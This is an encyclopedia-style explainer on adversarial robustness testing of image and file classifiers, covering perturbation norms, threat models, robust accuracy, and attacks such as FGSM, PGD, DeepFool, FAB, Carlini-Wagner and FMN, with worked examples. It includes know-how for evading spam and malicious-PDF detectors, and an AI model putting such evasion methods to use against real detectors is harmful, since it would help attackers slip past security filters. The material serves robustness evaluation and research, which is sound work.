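# Adversarial Robustness Testing and the Search for Weak Classes

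## What an adversarial robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness testing evaluates a machine-learning model by searching for small changes to its inputs that make it give wrong answers. Engineers apply it mostly to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into fixed categories, such as photographs into "cat" or "truck" and files into "malicious" or "harmless". An ordinary accuracy test measures how often a classifier is right on data collected in the usual way, while an adversarial test measures how often it stays right under the most damaging change the tester can find within a stated limit. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Adversarial Robustness Testing* lists road-sign recognition, spam filtering, credit scoring and medical imaging among the technique's uses.

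Some of these uses involve a real opponent, such as a spammer, but the search is also useful without one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A directed search may find the failure quickly.

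### Scores, margin and decision boundary

A classifier is a function from an input to one score per class. The input x is a list of numbers. For a colour image 32 pixels high and 32 wide, the list contains the red, green and blue levels of every pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. In neural networks, the raw scores are called logits.

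The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a competing class. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat the scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.3 for "dog" and 0.6 for "deer". The margin is 0.8 over "dog" and 3.5 over "deer". The runner-up class is the wrong class with the highest score, here "dog". The model misclassifies the picture if any margin falls below zero.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal, so the slightest change can switch the predicted class. With only two classes, the model needs just one score, g(x). It classifies x as "harmless" when g(x) is negative and "malicious" otherwise, so the boundary lies where g(x) = 0.

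An input's distance from a class boundary depends on both the margin and how steeply the margin falls as the input changes. If the margin over "dog" is 0.8 and falls by at most 2 per unit of change, the input reaches that boundary after 0.4 units. If the margin over "deer" is 3.5 but falls by 10 per unit, the input reaches that boundary after only 0.35 units. In a linear model, the steepness is the same everywhere, so dividing the margin by the steepness gives the exact distance. In a neural network, the steepness varies, so a tester has to search for the smallest change that reaches a boundary.

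### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation, written δ, is a list of changes, one for each number in the input x, and the altered input is x + δ. To say that a perturbation is small, the tester needs a measure of its size, called a norm. The table applies the four norms in common use to the perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Value for (3, −4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many entries change | 2 |
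| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs | 7 |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of the squared changes | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 4 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the test allows. For images, it is usually 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files commonly store each colour level as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each level change by up to 8 steps, so a red level of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 levels of a small image may change by that much at once, each either up or down.

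*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark and ranking of robust image classifiers, uses this ℓ∞ budget for small images and, separately, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The two allow quite different changes. Moving every level by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget allows a single level to jump by 127 steps if nothing else changes, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and its ε. Researchers choose the usual budgets so that the true label should stay the same. A picture of a cat altered within the budget is still a picture of a cat, so any other answer is an error.

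Other measures suit other kinds of data. When each input entry is either yes or no, Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0, because it counts the flipped entries, which is the natural way to measure change in such data.

### The threat model

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. The attacker may want any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong answer. In malware detection, for instance, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

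The type of data limits what an attacker can do, as does the budget. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) tested detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors' input was the number of times each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so the test only allowed the attacker to increase the counts. The budget capped the number of keywords added, which is an ℓ1 limit.

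As for knowledge, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels:

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole model and can compute its gradients, which give the rate at which a score or an error measure changes with each input number.
- In a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. Score-based attacks use the scores or confidence values that come back; decision-based attacks have only the final label.
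- Gray-box attacks lie in between. The attacker may know the model's design, for example, but not its trained parameters.

Keeping a detector's workings secret is weak protection. In one experiment, Biggio and colleagues hid the workings from the attacker, who collected 100 sample files, had the detector label them, and trained a substitute model on the labeled files. Attacks computed on the substitute got past the real detector almost as often as attacks computed on the detector itself.

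Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume an attacker who knows how the system works, a principle borrowed from cryptography. Within a given budget, a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the converse does not hold. They also advise stating the threat model in advance, because a claim of robustness without limits is either impossible to refute or trivially false. If a developer claims robustness up to an ℓ2 size of 1.5, an error found at size 3 does not refute the claim, though it may matter to anyone who plans to use the system.

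### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack that the attack turns into errors. Jung and Szyller (2026) explain this difference in denominators in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*.

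The difference can reverse a comparison. Take two invented models, each tested on the same 100 images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Turned into errors by the attack | 45 | 18 |
| Correct after the attack | 45 | 42 |
| Attack success rate | 45/90 = 50% | 18/60 = 30% |
| Robust accuracy | 45/100 = 45% | 42/100 = 42% |

Model A is right more often under attack, even though Model B has the lower attack success rate. That rate excludes the 40 images Model B misclassified before the attack. If the attack leaves initial errors as errors, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. For Model A, that is 0.90 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.45.

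An input should count towards robust accuracy only if the model is right under *every* perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. An attack tries only some of the perturbations, so when it fails, a better attack may still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Certification methods instead prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer, which gives a lower bound, often far below the true figure.

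### The discovery of adversarial examples

According to NIST, researchers knew by 2004 that a sender could get past simple spam filters with small, calculated edits. In 2013 two groups independently showed that an optimisation procedure could produce such changes for much more powerful models. Biggio and colleagues attacked neural networks and support vector machines, which separate two classes with a surface between them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF was almost always enough to get it past a linear support vector machine. The crude procedure raised the count of the most heavily weighted keyword to its ceiling, then moved on to the next. The collection held only 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, but a larger one would not have removed the weakness, which came from the detector's linear form.

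In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered to make a deep image classifier mislabel them. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 size that produced the label. They published ordinary photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, next to barely distinguishable copies, all of which it labelled "ostrich".

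Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Adversarial perturbations with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data. Many of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled a network trained on the other half, so the errors were not accidents of a single training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that the 2013 experiments had found adversarial examples in shallow models too, so they do not require a deep network.

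### Adversarial training

The most direct remedy is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's scores favour wrong answers over the right one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the aim in one formula, where θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over pairs of an input x and its correct label y:

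min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner "max" is an attack that finds the perturbation within the budget most harmful to the current model. The outer "min" is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking each batch of images and then adjusting the parameters. The repeated attacks require much more computation, and the resulting models usually lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs. Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% on small colour photographs against the strongest attacks they tried. By 2021, the best RobustBench entry for the same kind of images had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and an accuracy of 92.23% on unaltered images.

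### Three datasets, and why classes matter

Much of the research on class-by-class robustness uses three public image collections. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes two of them. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, arranged in twenty broader groups such as "fish" and "trees". Images in both are 32 by 32 pixels. The third, usually called ImageNet, comes from the ImageNet (2012) recognition challenge and has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. The organisers released its test images without labels, so researchers generally test on the 50,000 labelled validation images.

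| Dataset | Classes | Test images per class | ℓ∞ budget in RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 on average (validation set) | 4/255 |

The number of test images per class (third column) limits how precisely a tester can measure accuracy on a single class. Each image accounts for 0.1 percentage points of a class's accuracy in CIFAR-10, 1 point in CIFAR-100 and about 2 points in ImageNet.

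Robust accuracy on a whole test set is an average over the classes, so models with very different per-class results can have the same score. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model under attack correctly classifies 60% of the images in each of nine classes and 5% in the tenth. Its robust accuracy is 54.5%, the same as that of a model at 54.5% in every class. Croce and colleagues did find large differences between classes in the models they collected, with accuracy on "deer" falling especially far under ℓ∞ attacks. A weak class affects the average less when there are more classes. In ImageNet, failing on every image in one class lowers the overall figure by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

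## How gradients produce a perturbation

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 levels in a small colour image take up to 17 values, from 8 steps below the original to 8 steps above it. The number of possible perturbations has about 3,780 digits, so no tester can try them all. White-box attacks instead use the model's gradient, which gives the most damaging direction of change for every level at once.

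### The gradient with respect to the input

Training a neural network also uses gradients. The software calculates how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how the loss changes with each input number. The result, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each input number. If the entry for one pixel's red level is 0.5, raising that level by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. If the entry is negative, lowering the level raises the loss.

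Calculating the gradient takes a forward pass, from the input to the loss, and a backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back to the input. Together, the two passes produce all 3,072 entries of the gradient. Changing one level at a time and measuring the loss would take 3,072 extra forward passes.

For a small perturbation, the separate effects roughly add up. If gᵢ is the i-th entry of the gradient, then

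L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This is a linear approximation, because it assumes that the gradient stays the same as the input changes.

### The fast gradient sign method

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries do. The attacker can therefore maximise each product gᵢδᵢ separately. The product is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the budget allows, so the best perturbation is

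δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves each input entry by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.03, the perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) and the predicted rise is 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024. The third entry moves as far as the first, though its gradient is only a fifth as large, because the limit ε applies to each entry separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient.

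For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM gives exactly the most damaging perturbation. In the 2014 experiments, the error rate of a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a large budget that still leaves the digits readable. The method also worked on nonlinear models. At the same budget, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

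Those networks had no defence, and undefended models still fail this way. In a tutorial for Captum, a software library for examining neural networks, FGSM with a budget of about 19/255 cuts the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 classifier from 57.2% to 3.0%.

The same approximation works for the margin. Jung and Szyller estimate the lowest margin an attack could reach within the budget by subtracting ε times the ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient from the margin. They use this estimate to pick out training images likely to lie near a decision boundary.

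### Why a tuned change beats random noise

Suppose the margin is a linear function of 3,072 inputs, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, changing one input can move the margin by at most 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.000314.

A tuned perturbation lowers each input with a positive weight and raises each input with a negative weight. All 3,072 changes then reduce the margin, by a total of 3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.96.

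If each input instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, about half the changes lower the margin and half raise it, so their effects mostly cancel. The total effect averages zero, with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.017. The tuned change has an effect √3,072, or about 55, times as large as this standard deviation.

The tuned perturbation lowers a margin of 0.8, like that of the cat in the previous section, to −0.16, so the picture is misclassified. A perturbation with random signs would need an effect 46 standard deviations from the average to cause an error. Yet the two perturbations have the same size in every norm, since each entry of both is +ε or −ε.

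The advantage grows with the number of input values, because the tuned effect is proportional to that number and the random effect only to its square root. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio of the two effects is about 388. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used this growth to argue that adversarial examples can arise even in a linear model, where many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Earlier explanations had supposed that they required a highly nonlinear model.

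The attacker does best when all the weights are equal in size. In general, the ratio of a tuned change's effect to that of a typical random one is the ℓ1 norm of the weights divided by their ℓ2 norm. If only 100 of the 3,072 weights were nonzero, and those were equal in size, the ratio would be 10.

### Where the linear picture breaks

In a deep network, the gradient at x describes the network's behavior only near x. Many networks consist of units whose output is zero below a threshold and increases linearly above it. As the input changes, some units switch on and others switch off, which changes the gradient.

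A single large step can overshoot. For example, suppose an input u starts at 0, may move by up to 1, and has the loss u − u². The slope at 0 is positive, so FGSM moves u all the way to 1, where the loss is 0, the same as at the start. Two steps of 0.25 move u to 0.25 and then to 0.5, where the slope is zero and the loss is at its maximum of 0.25.

Mądry and colleagues found signs of this curvature in real networks. As the budget grew, the perturbations that raised the loss most aligned less and less with the gradient at the original image, and some even pointed partly against it. Networks they trained on FGSM perturbations with a large budget resisted FGSM but had no robustness to attacks with several steps.

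### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Earlier attacks had already repeated the FGSM step; PGD adds a random start, as Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, explain. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the procedure is:

1. **Start.** Add a random number between −ε and ε to each entry of the input.
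2. **Step.** Calculate the gradient at the current point, and move each entry by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. **Project.** If an entry is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest value within the budget.
4. **Clip.** If an entry is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1, so that the result is still a valid image.
5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

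In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ) )

The attack climbs the loss, but the name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

In the previous section's example, the budget keeps a red level of 120 between 112 and 128. Suppose the level starts at 125 and the step size α is 2 levels. If the gradient is positive twice, the level moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the level moves back down to 126. FGSM can't make that correction because it computes the gradient only once. For a level that was originally 252, the budget allows values up to 260, but clipping limits the level to 255.

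Mismatched scales and rounding can spoil the result. The budget has to be on the same scale as the model's inputs. Captum's tutorial rescales levels to run from −1 to 1, which turns a budget of 8/255 into 16/255. PGD produces fractional levels, but an image file stores whole ones, so saving the image rounds them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that rounding slightly weakened their attack, so a tester should check the rounded image too.

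The extra steps matter most for models trained to resist attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. A tester who stopped at FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded each step of the attack on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The undefended network usually failed at the first step, while the two adversarially trained networks failed later or not at all in 20 steps. The study also compared the directions of successive gradients, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained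 with ε = 0.2, so the second network's original gradient was a poor guide after a single step. Yet at the larger budget, the second network had a robust accuracy of 68%, against 8% for the first, so a steady gradient does not indicate robustness. The study covers only one dataset and one small network design.

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Hou and colleagues estimate that an attack of 20 to 100 steps takes about 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once.

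### Cross-entropy loss and margin loss

PGD can raise any loss that has a usable gradient, and the choice can decide whether the attack succeeds. The usual one is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. It first turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to 1, then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))  and  CE = −log p_y

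Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give its gradient, which can be rearranged as

∇ₓCE = Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes i

Each term raises a wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. If a cat image scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.3 for "dog" and 0.6 for "deer", the weights are 0.30 for "dog" and 0.02 for "deer", so the attack mostly raises the "dog" score relative to the "cat" score.

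When the model is very confident, all the wrong classes have probabilities near zero, and the gradient almost vanishes. Multiplying all three of the cat's scores by 10 changes no prediction, but it cuts the weight on "dog" to about 0.0003. Multiplying them by 100 cuts it to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the corresponding input entry does not move. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding errors can also distort gradients that have not reached zero.

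Gradients can be zero even in ordinary models with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In one network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles tested. The researchers traced the problem in one image, which scored 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the software rounded to zero.

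Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though the model is not robust. Croce and Hein demonstrated it on a CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero in almost every entry, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which does not change any prediction, restored the gradient, and the measured robust accuracy was then much lower.

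Margin loss avoids the probabilities altogether. It is the highest wrong score minus the correct score:

margin loss = max over i ≠ y of (zᵢ) − z_y

The margin loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient has no factor that shrinks as the model grows more confident. When Mahmood and colleagues let the attack change every pixel to any value, the ballot network's robust accuracy was 100% with cross-entropy loss and 0% with margin loss.

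Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for finding the smallest perturbation that causes a chosen error, and cross-entropy did worst. Its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example, about half a million times as large. The class scores changed almost linearly between the two images, which makes them easier to optimise.

Maximising cross-entropy can also select a perturbation that leaves the prediction correct when another would cause an error. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, so the prediction is still correct and the loss is 0.92. Another gives the correct class 0.48 and a single wrong class 0.52, which makes the prediction wrong but gives a loss of only 0.73. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which the perturbation with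 the highest cross-entropy leaves the prediction correct, while maximising the margin loss finds an error.

The gradient of margin loss depends only on the highest-scoring wrong class, so it jumps when a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring. *MMA Training* (2018) found that this makes training unstable. Cross-entropy avoids these jumps by shifting its weight between classes gradually.

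Margin loss usually makes a stronger attack than cross-entropy, but not always. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 15 CIFAR-10 models, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Margin loss gave the lower robust accuracy on 12 of them, generally by 1 to 3 percentage points, and cross-entropy gave the lower accuracy on the other three, by up to 1 point. On one of the 12, the gap was much larger, with robust accuracy of 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.07% under margin loss. When Yu and colleagues rescaled the scores at each step to limit the rounding errors, cross-entropy brought that model's robust accuracy down to 40.12%, so rounding errors had caused nearly all of its apparent advantage under ordinary cross-entropy.

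## Finding the smallest change that causes an error

PGD searches for an error within a perturbation budget that the tester sets in advance. If it finds one within 8/255, the tester still does not know whether 3/255 would have been enough. A minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

### Three meanings of "fastest"

The "fastest path to failure" can mean any of three things:

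- **The smallest perturbation.** This is the distance from the input to the nearest error, in a stated norm. It depends only on the model and the input.
- **The fewest model queries.** This is the amount of computation an attack needs to find an error, so it depends on the attack as well. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count every forward pass and every backward pass as one query, which makes a step of PGD cost two.
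- **The wrong class most easily reached.** This is the class whose boundary is nearest to the input. It need not be the runner-up class.

A quick attack may return a large perturbation. In *Adversarial Inputs to Image Classifiers*, Thoemmes (2025) attacked one photograph of a golden retriever in several ways. DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, took 21.5 seconds to change the classifier's label to "Labrador retriever", with a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.14. PGD, aimed at "digital clock", took 0.23 seconds, but its perturbation was about 14 times as large. The attacks had different goals, so these times and sizes do not show which is better.

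### The minimum-norm problem

For an input x with correct label y, the problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to: the model's answer for x + δ is not y, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

The size of the best δ is the input's true distance to an error. If the model already misclassifies x, the distance is zero.

In a linear model, the distance to the boundary with a wrong class i is the margin divided by its steepness, as long as the limits of 0 and 1 do not get in the way:

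distance to class i = (z_y − z_i) / ‖∇ₓ(z_y − z_i)‖

In the formula for the distance to each wrong class, the denominator is the ℓ2 norm of the gradient if the tester measures perturbations in ℓ2, and the ℓ1 norm if the tester uses ℓ∞. The smallest of these distances over all the wrong classes is the size of the smallest change that causes an error.

Neural networks have no formula for the smallest change that causes an error, and exact methods are too slow for large networks, as Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Testers therefore rely on attacks that search for a small change that causes an error but aren't guaranteed to find the smallest.

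### An example with three classes

Take a linear model with two inputs and three classes, whose scores are

A = 2x₁ + x₂,  B = x₁ + 2x₂,  C = 3.9 − 2x₁

At the input (1, 0.6), the scores are 2.6 for A, 2.2 for B and 1.9 for C. The correct class is A, and B is the runner-up.

| | Boundary with B | Boundary with C |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of A | x₁ − x₂ = 0.4 | 4x₁ + x₂ − 3.9 = 0.7 |
| Gradient of the margin | (1, −1) | (4, 1) |
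| ℓ∞ distance | 0.4/2 = 0.20 | 0.7/5 = 0.14 |
| Nearest point in ℓ∞ | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.86, 0.46) |
| ℓ2 distance | 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.283 | 0.7/√17 ≈ 0.170 |
| Nearest point in ℓ2 | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.835, 0.559) |

C is nearer in both norms, even though its score is lower than B's, because the margin over C falls much faster.

Now suppose that a tester runs FGSM on the cross-entropy loss with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. An error exists within this budget, because the boundary with C is only 0.14 away. The model gives B a probability of 0.31 and C a probability of 0.23, so the gradient of the loss is

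0.31 · (−1, 1) + 0.23 · (−4, −1) = (−1.23, 0.08)

Lowering x₁ helps both wrong classes. Raising x₂ helps B but hurts C, and the sign follows B because B has the higher probability. The attack therefore moves to (0.85, 0.75), where the scores are 2.45, 2.35 and 2.20. The predicted class is still A, so the attack has failed.

An attack aimed at C lowers both inputs to reach (0.85, 0.45). The scores there are 2.15, 1.75 and 2.20, so the predicted class is C.

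Splitting the cross-entropy attack into smaller steps does not help, because the signs of the gradient stay the same all the way to (0.85, 0.75). Margin loss leads to the same point, since its gradient depends only on B. With very small steps, an attack from a random starting point within the budget reaches the error about 28% of the time. Pure random testing would do far worse, because the errors fill only about 0.35% of the square that the budget allows.

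The wrong class with the highest score is not always the one that takes the smallest change to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, used the ratio of margin to steepness to choose target classes for real networks. On two ImageNet pictures, attacks aimed at the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores succeeded where AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, had failed. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Such cases were rare. On nine robust models, choosing targets by this ratio lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points, which suggests that the nine highest-scoring wrong classes usually include one that an attack can reach.

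### Stepping to the nearest estimated boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extend the linear formula to neural networks by applying it repeatedly:

1. At the current point, calculate the margin over every wrong class and the gradient of each margin.
2. Divide each margin by the norm of its gradient to estimate the distance to each boundary, and choose the nearest.
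3. Move straight to that estimated boundary.
4. If the model's answer has changed, stop. Otherwise, repeat from the new point.

Finally, DeepFool lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. In the three-class example, the estimates are exact, so the attack moves toward C and reaches that boundary in one step. A network's boundary is curved, and each new gradient corrects the previous estimate. With two classes, the procedure is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

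On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest budget that fooled 90% of the images. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image, about ten times as long as FGSM.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. It computes each step from the current image, without accounting for how far that image is from the original, and stops at the first error.

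The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, addresses both weaknesses. Like DeepFool, it estimates the nearest boundary at each step. It then finds two points on that boundary, one nearest to the current point and the other nearest to the original input, and moves to a weighted average of the two:

next point = (1 − α) · P(current point) + α · P(original input)

Here P(·) is the nearest point on the estimated boundary. The weight α pulls the search back towards the original input. Croce and Hein limit it to 0.1 for small images because the estimate is reliable only near the current point. They also lengthen each step slightly to cross the boundary sooner.

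When FAB reaches an error, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and continues from there, so it can follow the boundary to smaller and smaller perturbations. At the end, it searches the line between the closest error it found and the original input for the exact point where the line crosses the boundary.

Both attacks need the gradient of every class's score at every step, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein therefore offer a version of FAB that steps towards the boundary of one chosen class but still counts any error along the way as a success.

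### Balancing size against error

The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* turns the requirement that the model must err into a penalty. For a chosen target class t, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( highest other score − score of t, 0 )

The penalty is zero once t has the highest score. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the size of the perturbation.

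If c is too small, the perturbation that minimizes the objective leaves the answer unchanged. In the three-class example, with C as the target, the minimum for small c is at δ = −(c/2) · (4, 1). At c = 0.04, this moves the input to (0.92, 0.58), which still belongs to A. The minimum reaches the boundary only when c is at least 1.4/17, or about 0.082. In a network, if c is very large, the early steps reduce only the penalty, and the search may settle on a needlessly large perturbation.

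Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest value of c for which the attack succeeds. When they compared objectives, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target.

Clipping the entries to between 0 and 1 can stall the search, because an entry pushed far past the limit no longer affects the loss. The attack avoids this by adjusting a variable w and writing the altered image as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w.

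The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ norms need different procedures. The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. The ℓ0 version of the attack runs the ℓ2 version, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, and holds that pixel at its original value. It repeats this until the ℓ2 version can no longer find an error. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent can swing back and forth between two entries of the perturbation. The ℓ∞ version penalises every entry above a ceiling, and lowers the ceiling by 10% whenever every entry is below it.

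A tester can find the smallest change that causes any error by running the attack once for each wrong class and keeping the smallest result. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 distance was 1.36 to the nearest of the nine wrong classes and 2.60 to the farthest.

### Adjusting the budget during the search

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, adapt PGD to the minimum-norm problem by letting the budget change at every step. Their fast minimum-norm attack, FMN, first updates ε:

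- If the attack has not yet found any error, it sets ε to the current perturbation's size plus the estimated remaining distance, which is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient.
- If the current point is an error, it reduces ε by a small percentage, to see whether a smaller perturbation will do.
- If the current point is not an error but an earlier one was, it increases ε by a small percentage.

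The attack then takes one gradient step to lower the margin and projects the result back within the new ε. The search swings across the boundary while moving along it towards a smaller perturbation. The percentage shrinks over the run, from 5% or 30% to 0.01% in the paper's tests, so the swings get smaller. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a later version that starts with no limit on ε, so the first steps are unconstrained.

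FMN works in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and needs only one gradient per step. It uses the gradient of the margin over the highest-scoring wrong class, so it can miss a closer class. In the three-class example, FMN's first estimate is ε = 0.4/2 = 0.20, the distance to B. The attack moves toward B and settles at about 0.20, although C is only 0.14 away. A run targeting C would find the smaller perturbation.

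Pintor and colleagues compare the attacks' speed by plotting median perturbation size against the number of queries, counting only forward passes. On three robust CIFAR-10 models, FMN needed an average of only 14 to 22 queries to find ℓ∞ perturbations within 10% of the size it reached at 1,000 queries.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

The size of a perturbation that causes an error is only an upper bound on the true distance, because a smaller perturbation might also cause an error.

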